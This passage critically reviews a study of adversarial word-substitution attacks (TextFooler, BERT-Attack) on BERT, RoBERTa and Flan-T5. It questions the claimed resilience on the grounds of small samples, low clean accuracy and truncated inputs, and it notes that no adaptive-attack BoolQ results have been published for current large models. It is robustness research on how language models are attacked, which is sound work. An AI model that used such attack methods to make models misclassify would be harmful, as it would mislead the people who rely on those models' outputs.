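Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) conclude in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* that RoBERTa-base and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, are remarkably resilient. The models have only 125 and 250 million parameters, and the tests cover film-review sentiment (SST-2) and questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD v2), not BoolQ.

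| Model | Attack | Correct answers attacked | Accuracy before and after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | TextFooler | 48 | 48% to 3% | 94% |
| BERT-base | BERT-Attack | 7 | 35% to 0% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-Attack | 7 | 35% to 35% | 0% |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | not stated | 35% to 35% | 0% |

Seven failed attacks are too few to support a claim of complete resilience. If each attack had a 35% chance of success, all seven would still fail about 5% of the time. The summary of results also gives RoBERTa's accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would mean only four correct answers in a sample of 20.

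The low clean accuracies are a bigger problem. BERT scored 48% on two-way sentiment classification, which is no better than chance, while BERT-base scored 91.9% on the same dataset in Ivgi and Berant's tests. RoBERTa may have resisted every attack because it gave the same output for every text, like the always-"yes" model. Gidatkar and colleagues report that RoBERTa's inputs were about nine words long, which is too short to contain a Wikipedia passage, so it is unclear whether the model received the text it needed.

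They interpret the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as the computation its defence required, but the attacker made those queries, and RoBERTa had no added defence in this test.

### Current models and the missing BoolQ test

There appears to be no published BoolQ result under an adaptive word-substitution attack for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3, Mistral-7B or Gemini 2.5 Flash, or for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models released in 2026, though a small test in a paper on another subject would be easy to miss. Results for GPT-2 are not a substitute, because that model was far smaller and used a classification head.

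Newer models are not necessarily robust just because they are larger. GPT-4o did better than Llama-3-8B under CEAttack, but *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found no general trend between model size and attack success, even though larger models answered more of the original questions correctly. Its attacks are adaptive, but they rewrite whole questions while trying to preserve their meaning, which allows much freer changes than word substitution. The tests on closed models used only 100 examples, which is enough to find large weaknesses but not to rank models with close scores.
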